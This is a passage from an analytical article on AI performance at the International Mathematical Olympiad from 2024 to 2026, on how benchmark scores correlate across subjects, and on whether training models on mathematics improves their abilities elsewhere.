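AlphaProof's most impressive success was problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. It asks for a proof that any function with one property also has another. People usually start by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. Epoch AI found that AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, which amounts to a long and tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide looks like this one. Epoch AI suspects that this approach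 would fail on most interesting mathematics. The proof is correct, but it is much weaker evidence of insight than a student's solution would have been.

Contestants also had to read the problems themselves, whereas experts translated them into Lean for AlphaProof. This was a limited advantage, because in a side experiment DeepMind's translation program correctly formalised all three problems that AlphaProof solved. A more serious limit was that AlphaProof could attempt only problems that had been translated into Lean. Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

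The training method could be applied to more kinds of tasks than the system it produced. DeepMind had already used similar methods to play board games and find faster sorting algorithms, so there was good reason to expect them to work on other tasks whose results can be reliably checked. The silver-medal score was only weak evidence that they would succeed at tasks without such a check.

### Two gold medals in 2025

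The gold medal that Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on came in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the announcements by OpenAI's researchers. They reported that an experimental language model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English during two 4.5-hour sessions, without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and earned 35 points.

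Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score in Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison notes that Gemini solved the same five problems. The olympiad's own organisers marked Gemini's work, and Dawn quoted their president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the result. Both models scored just enough points for gold, and five students beat them with perfect scores.

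OpenAI presented its result as progress towards general reasoning. Alexander Wei said the company had advanced general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computation while a model works on a problem, rather than relying on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". His colleague Noam Brown contrasted the model with programs that master Go or poker and do little else. In a statement reproduced on Redwood Research's blog, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system". He added that future models would use the same techniques, but the company would not release one this good at mathematics for many months.

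A general-purpose model may still have had a lot of practice on olympiad problems, and OpenAI's researchers did not describe their techniques in enough detail to rule this out. DeepMind was more open about its preparation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company as saying that it trained Gemini on theorem-proving data and gave it good solutions to earlier problems, along with general tips for approaching the IMO. The article points out that contestants prepare far more than this. That is a fair defence of the medal, but it is unclear how well Gemini would have done without this help, which makes it harder to judge how much its score implies about unfamiliar tasks.

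### Did the medals reveal a new ability?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the two medals told observers little about progress, mainly because the problems happened to be the wrong ones. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, in which 5 is easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal":

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | What the models did |
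|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one earlier IMO since 2000 had five of its six problems rated 25 or below, and only two earlier problems had been rated 50.

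Earlier systems had already solved problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025, Google announced that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, could sometimes solve IMO problem 3. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. To show something new, the models needed a problem harder than these but easier than problem 6, and the 2025 olympiad did not have one. A model with a new kind of mathematical ability and one without it could easily have earned the same 35 points, so the score was almost no evidence either way about such an ability (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

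One weakness in this argument is that the ratings measure how hard a problem is for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for contestants, but none of the public models solved it in tests by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. The problem concerns a triangular grid with *n* dots along each side and *n* straight lines that together pass through every dot. The task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

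There are 3*n* − 3 dots around the edge. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n*, which is too few when *n* is 4 or more. So at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it along with its dots leaves a smaller triangle with *n* − 1 dots on each side and *n* − 1 lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to a triangle with three dots on each side, where a short check shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

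A person can see this step in a drawing, but both experimental models used paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Epoch AI attributes their reliance on algebra to a lack of spatial intuition, and guesses that the models just needed more thinking time to find a way around it. If so, solving problem 1 was an improvement on the public models, but not evidence that the experimental models could reason about space.

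Epoch AI had also expected less before the contest. It gave a 60 percent chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and only a 5 percent chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a creative solution. The models' success on problem 3 should therefore have surprised Epoch AI, but it could reasonably reply that the problem was unusually easy for a problem 3. The obvious approach of substituting prime numbers into the given condition nearly solves it.

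### Reliability and hard-to-verify tasks

Epoch AI did concede one real advance in the models' apparent ability to follow standards that people apply by judgement. No program could check proofs written in ordinary English, and each model could submit only one solution per problem, yet all five of its proofs were free of logical gaps. Epoch AI thought this ability could matter far beyond mathematics, in any field where experts recognise good work but cannot easily test it.

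Brown made the stronger claim that OpenAI's new techniques made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". He contrasted AIME, where each answer is a whole number, with the olympiad, where a proof can run to several pages and take experts hours to mark.

Critics objected that proofs are a poor example of a task whose results are hard to check. Anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it, so training might have given the model something like an internal proof checker, which would be useless for planning or negotiation. They also pointed out that AlphaProof had done well at the IMO without any general ability. Others replied that Brown only meant that proofs were much harder to check than numerical answers.

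Both sides are partly right, because tasks differ in how easily and conclusively their answers can be judged. A program can mark an AIME answer instantly. Checking a proof written in English takes an expert's time, but experts nearly always agree in the end. People may never agree on the best wedding plan. The 2025 results were good evidence that language models could progress from the first kind of task to the second, but they provided much less evidence about the third, for which no similar standard exists.

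### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced that their models Celia and dots-note-3.0 had scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai (NDTV, *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*). RedNote, which runs a social media app, said that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking and that the rules banned human help. Seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42. Richard Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that RedNote's model was the lightest of three in its family.

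General-purpose models that the public could use did equally well. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each problem without tools, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave all six full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, tried four leading models, including one from OpenAI, and reported 42 points for each.

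These scores fill much of the gap that Epoch AI had complained about. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) reports that the British team came equal eighth out of 117 countries, yet five of its six members scored 0 or 1 on both problem 3 and problem 6. One of those five still won gold, because the threshold was only 29 points. The 2026 contest therefore had two problems that most very strong students could not solve, and the best models solved both. The scores show that models could solve more than the easier problems, though they don't measure how creative the solutions were.

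Gold also became cheap to win, so a medal no longer distinguished the most capable models from much cheaper ones. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which markers graded proofs from eight models without knowing which model had written each one. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points with 12 cents' worth of computation. Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, cost about 140 times as much.

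The models of 2026 also make it possible to check part of OpenAI's claim. Anthropic published scores for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many tasks outside mathematics, including these, in percent:

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Changing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 70.6 | 62.6 |
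| Professional questions about health (HealthBench Professional) | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| Unfamiliar games with unexplained rules (ARC-AGI-3) | 30.2 | 7.8 |

AlphaProof could not have attempted any of these tasks. OpenAI was right that olympiad mathematics at this level does not require a specialised system, and released models can now combine it with many other skills. But these scores don't show whether the techniques behind the 2025 medal improved the other skills. The newer models also differ from their predecessors in size, data and the rest of their training, and any of these could have improved both the mathematics and the other skills.

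The reliability that impressed Epoch AI has carried over only partly to legal work. On one legal benchmark, Claude Opus 5 met 94 percent of the marking criteria on average, but it met every criterion in only 24 percent of the tasks. Meeting every criterion is a severe standard, because half of the tasks had 56 or more. Still, a lawyer would have had to correct something in most of the documents, while the markers found no mistakes in the same model's olympiad proofs.

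### How the method changes what a medal implies

AI scored 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Viewed alone, these scores look like steady progress by one kind of machine. They established that AI could solve most, and later all, of the problems in a very difficult contest. They were also a fair guide to further progress in mathematics. In July 2025, the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* cited an expert who thought AI was less than a year away from helping to solve open research problems, and in 2026 AI solved some.

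The scores were a much worse guide to breadth. The system that earned the silver-medal score in 2024 could not summarise a newspaper article, and an observer could have predicted this from knowing that AlphaProof only wrote Lean. The 2025 models could summarise one, but observers could have predicted this without any medal, since much weaker language models had been summarising articles for years. The 2025 models' breadth came mainly from training on huge amounts of varied text, which observers knew about before the contest.

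The 2025 medal showed that a model already capable in many areas could now carry out a long argument without a formal checker to catch its mistakes. The more of that skill came from practice on olympiad proofs, the less reason the result gave to expect better performance in law or planning. OpenAI had not disclosed how much of it did.

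## Do models that are better at mathematics also do better elsewhere?

The ranking claim is that models that do better at mathematics also do better elsewhere. Testing it requires comparing many models, whereas an olympiad medal describes only one system. Developers and independent testers have published thousands of benchmark scores, so researchers can check the claim directly, and it has mostly held. The reason is harder to find, but it matters to anyone who sees a model's mathematics score jump and wonders whether its other abilities have improved too.

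### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks, according to its summary and description of the method, though one caption says 17. It uses Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the same models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit benchmarks because scores bunch together near 0 and 100 percent, where a small gap in scores can reflect a large difference in ability.

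The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so scores correlated almost as strongly across subjects as within them. Some pairs had only five models in common, so their correlations are uncertain.

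Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report every pair for 12 tests and 591 models, most of them small by today's standards. They used ordinary correlations, which do take account of the gaps. The table shows how two of their mathematics tests correlated with tests of other subjects:

| Other test | GSM8K (school word problems) | Statistics, algebra and econometrics |
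|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Resolving ambiguous sentences (WinoGrande) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Health and medicine | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The two mathematics tests correlated at 0.80 with each other, so a model's score in algebra and statistics was a slightly better predictor of its medical knowledge than of its school arithmetic. Five of the 12 tests were mathematical. On average, they correlated at 0.64 both with each other and with the other seven, while those seven correlated at 0.91 among themselves. The mathematics tests were therefore somewhat distinct from the others but did not form a group of their own. Part of the reason is that three of them were short and gave less consistent scores, which lowers any correlation.

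### How release dates inflate correlations

These figures pool old models with new ones. The invented scores below illustrate how pooling can affect the results. Rank 1 is the best of the eight models.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Law | Mathematics rank | Law rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 92 | 84 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2025 | 88 | 75 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2025 | 81 | 89 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2025 | 76 | 80 | 4 | 3 |
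| E | 2022 | 24 | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 2022 | 19 | 44 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 2022 | 12 | 31 | 7 | 8 |
| H | 2022 | 8 | 40 | 8 | 6 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For all eight models the squared differences add up to 20, so *ρ* = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76, slightly above Epoch AI's median. For the four models from 2025 they add up to 10, so *ρ* = 1 − 60/60 = 0, and the four from 2022 give 0 as well. The whole correlation comes from the newer models being better at both subjects. Someone choosing between the 2025 models would learn nothing about law from their mathematics scores.

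Epoch AI warns that release dates help explain why FrontierMath correlates so strongly with other benchmarks. One benchmark in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

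Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models and five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then measured how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 percent of the variation on GSM8K and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The remaining differences still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its age tended to be good at other things for its age too.

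Among these few models, the correlations depended heavily on which mathematics test was used. With the time trend removed, MATH, a test of competition mathematics, correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, correlated at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond but at 0.90 with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

Krakauer also compared models released around the same time, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

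| Period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 |

The fall would matter if it were real, because developers began training models to reason at length in late 2024. But four models are far too few to establish it, as he acknowledges. The best models were also close to the maximum score on GSM8K and MMLU by then, so small differences between them could have been mostly luck.

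Unrelated benchmarks can even seem related because they were released around the same time. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* tries to group tests by which models do well on them. Many scores were missing, and when the author filled the gaps with average scores, the groups mostly reflected when each benchmark came out. A better method grouped competition mathematics with GPQA Diamond. It put FrontierMath in a different group, with visual puzzles and long software tasks, and the author could find little in common among these except that they were recent, difficult and beyond older models. It put chess puzzles in another group with software engineering and office work, which is surprising because Deep Blue could only play chess. The author has little confidence that the groups will last.

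### Finding a general component

If nearly all tests correlate, a single number may summarise most of them. Principal component analysis is a way of finding that number. Write *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₖ for a model's scores on *k* benchmarks, rescaled so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and the same spread. A component is a weighted sum of them:

*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ.

The analysis chooses the weights that make *C* vary as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would make *C* vary more. When the tests agree about which models are good, all the weights are positive and similar, and *C* is much like an average score. The second component varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, so it describes how models of the same general level differ.

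If every pair among *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for a share of the variance equal to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Four tests that correlate at 0.73 give 80 percent. Four uncorrelated tests give 25 percent and 40 give 2.5 percent, so the percentage means little unless the number of tests is also reported.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in the scores. Its weights were all positive, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock version of AIME, 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The mathematics benchmarks generally had weights similar to the others, though FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, had a lower weight of 0.19.

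The second component had positive and negative weights. These were the largest:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
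| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component does better than its general level suggests on agentic tasks, which take many steps, and worse on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

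### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Psychologists usually prefer a related method called factor analysis. It treats each score as partly the result of a few hidden factors and partly specific to the test. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are linked, where 0 means no link and a value near 1 means a very close one.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K loaded at 0.96 on reasoning and only 0.04 on comprehension, and MATH, another mathematics benchmark, also loaded mainly on reasoning. So did tests of abstract patterns, while summarising news articles and answering questions about stories loaded on comprehension. The reasoning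 and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51. In 2023, a mathematics score was therefore a much better guide to how well a model handled abstract patterns than to how well it summarised an article.

Twenty-nine models are too few for the method to be reliable, and the fit was poor by the usual standards. A second method, which is better suited to small samples, produced similar factors.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general factor and four group factors, but that structure did not work. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 66 percent of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The test of statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across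 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82 percent of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor with 66 percent, and a weaker one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90 percent, or 77 after removing the time trend |

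The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, blame these disagreements on changing models and narrow sets of tests. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model of a generation can write grammatical English, or if none can plan a long project, that ability will not appear as a factor. Psychologists can repeat a study years later and expect a similar answer because human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but AI researchers cannot expect this because the models change completely within a few years.

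The general factor may also partly reflect model size. Kearns built a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its abilities. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the usual method based on size, and had no single dominant factor. But size cannot be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at only 0.54 with the general factor, and models of equal size can differ greatly in how long and how well their developers trained them.

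Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the general factor from scores on five tests and correlating what was left. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he interpreted this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But removing what the tests share makes negative correlations almost inevitable, because a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average of about −0.25.

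### Is the general capability deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which a general component could appear. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

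Training on one task has produced broader abilities in some AI systems but not in others. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Correlated scores cannot show whether models have one shared ability or several separate ones. Suppose three companies spend $1 million, $2 million and $3 million respectively on each of mathematics, law and programming, and each million adds 20 points in that subject and nothing in the others. Their models score 20, 40 and 60 in every subject. All the correlations are 1, and the first principal component explains all the variance, even though the three abilities are separate. If the money had instead improved one shared ability, the scores could have been exactly the same. The two explanations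 would predict different scores only if a company spent everything on mathematics, and none of the three did.

Psychologists have had a similar debate about people for more than a century. Spearman thought that a general mental ability caused the correlations between tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that these correlations could also arise if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. Krakauer asks the same question about language models, whose training texts overlap.

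Real companies do not spread their effort quite evenly, so their models provide some evidence. Anthropic focused on agentic programming, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data and practice tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability alone determined performance. Even so, practice in one industry might turn out to help in many others.

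A better test would be a benchmark for something so unusual that no developer had prepared for it. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, and benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another provide better evidence.

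Models that are better at mathematics could also do better elsewhere either because the abilities are inherently linked or because developers tend to improve them together. If the second explanation is right, a mathematics score stops predicting other scores for any model whose developer focuses on mathematics. TinyGSM singled out mathematics on a small scale, with a tiny model that beat PaLM at school arithmetic.

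### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model a single number. Most models have taken only some of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To connect them, they assumed that

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *α* is 2, a model half a unit better should score 73 percent and a model half a unit worse should score 27. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared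 even if they have no test in common, provided that other models link their tests. The current index, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, so the existence of the index is not evidence that models have a single ability. However, its predictions can be checked against actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average *R*² of 0.81, meaning that the predictions account for about 81 percent of the variation in scores. Some errors formed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted at identifying places from photographs.

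Epoch AI also calculates the index from mathematics tests alone. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most Claude models had a lower index for mathematics than in general and a higher one for software. Anyone who judged them by mathematics alone would have underrated them as programmers. By May 2026 the mathematics gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the weakness may be disappearing. Either of two explanations would fit, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics specifically or improved its models in general.

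### Predicting how long a task a model can complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to real work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues tested how well the index and single benchmarks predict this. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models and checked its predictions on the rest:

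| Predictor | *R*² |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

FrontierMath appears to predict time horizons better than the combined index, which would be remarkable for a test of mathematics alone. But the check used only about four models, because only about ten had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Both measures have also risen steadily with release date, and any two measures that do so will fit each other well. Two of the 18 benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, had an *R*² below zero, meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. SWE-bench Verified should have been one of the best predictors, since METR's tasks include software engineering, and its failure suggests how unstable such small comparisons are. The index is the safer choice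 because its predictions were fitted to about twice as many models and it does not depend on one subject.

### Ability profiles

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed describing each model by 18 numbers, one for each ability, because a single number cannot show which tasks a model will fail. Nature published the study in April 2026. The researchers chose the abilities in advance, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and understanding other minds. GPT-4o then rated how much of each ability each of 16,108 benchmark questions required, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

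A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it has only 2 on the second scale, where the question demands 4. Its strength on the third scale does not help. Similarly, a model could be excellent at mathematics and still fail a question that requires some arithmetic and a lot of legal knowledge.

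Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict, using the ratings, whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the programs by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, as does using the model's average score as the prediction for every question. The programs averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The drop on new benchmarks was larger for models trained to reason at length, which were the strongest at mathematics.

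In the profiles, reasoning models were clearly better than others at quantitative and logical reasoning, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and answering questions about what other people think. This last result is less certain because it comes from only about 300 questions. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. In the comparison of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, reasoning at length likewise raised the AIME score much more than the MMLU-Pro score.

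Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that the method explains why researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason: their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. But the 15 models are now old, and the questions came from existing benchmarks, which rarely involve social understanding or long projects. Questions that demanded a lot of quantitative reasoning also tended to demand little everyday knowledge. Even these profiles therefore contain little evidence about tasks like planning a wedding, which requires quantitative reasoning, everyday knowledge and an understanding of what the guests want.

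## Does training a model on mathematics improve its reasoning elsewhere?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and compared their scores in other subjects before and after. Programming and science scores usually rose. Results on other tasks ranged from large gains to serious losses, depending on how the researchers trained the models and, in part, on how they measured the change.

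### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek made this kind of training famous with R1, which it released in January 2025. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, often 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program finds the final answer in each solution and compares it with the known answer. The solution earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
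3. Training makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

"Better" here means better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. In group relative policy optimisation, the method that DeepSeek developed and most of these teams used, a solution with reward *r* gets the weight

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no solution differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the choice of problems matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) removed problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times out of 16 and problems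 that a strong model never solved.

R1's results cannot show whether training on mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere, because DeepSeek also trained it on programming and other subjects. Its large lead over V3 on GAIA, a test of practical tasks, could have come from training in any of these subjects.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates solutions by a stronger model. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, reinforcement learning is "on-policy" because the model learns from its own attempts, while imitation is usually "off-policy" because the model learns from text written by someone else. On-policy learning teaches a model to avoid the mistakes it makes, but the feedback contains little information. If the model works out 5 + 2 × 3 as 21, the reward shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the model added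 before multiplying or made an arithmetic mistake.

### One model trained in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods directly. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters that Alibaba had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Another imitated solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written to problems from the same set, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. The scores are in percent:

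| Group | Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| | Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
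| | Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | Conversations about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| | Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| | Telling facts from inventions (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores. Imitation raised most of the mathematics scores almost as much but lowered 7 of the 12, some drastically. The two models had similar MATH-500 scores, 85.0 and 87.8, but one followed instructions far better than the other, a difference that a forecaster could not have predicted from those scores alone.

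### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index. For each test, they divide the gain by the score before training:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score.

The index for a group of tests is the group's average relative gain as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics. An index of 100 means the group's scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means the group's scores fell.

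The reinforcement learning model's relative gains in mathematics were 328.5, 308.6, 45.4 and 21.1 percent, which average 175.9 percent. Its gains on the non-reasoning tests were 182.0, 9.3, 1.2 and 14.0 percent, which average 51.6 percent. The index is 51.6 / 175.9, or about 29 percent.

Most of the index's 29 percent comes from CoQA, whose score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Because the starting score was so low, this 18-point rise counts as a gain of 182 percent. The same rise on IFEval would have counted as 26 percent. Without CoQA, the index would be under 5 percent.

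A low starting score may also reflect badly formatted answers more than a lack of ability. Models trained only to predict text often fail to put an answer in the format the marking program requires. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a base model scored 13 percent on MATH-500 largely for this reason. Something similar may have happened on ACPBench, where Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 percent and the smaller, older Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.7. If so, much of the apparent improvement in planning came from learning how to format answers.

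ACPBench dominates the index for other reasoning too. By the definition above, the index is 84 percent for reinforcement learning and 86 percent for imitation. Without ACPBench, it is 15 percent for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation. The 2025 version of the study instead reports 79.6 and 68.6 percent. It also gives the reinforcement learning model an average of 60.0 on the other reasoning tests, although the four scores average 51.0. These look like mistakes, but the reported indices put reinforcement learning ahead, while the indices calculated from the scores are about equal.

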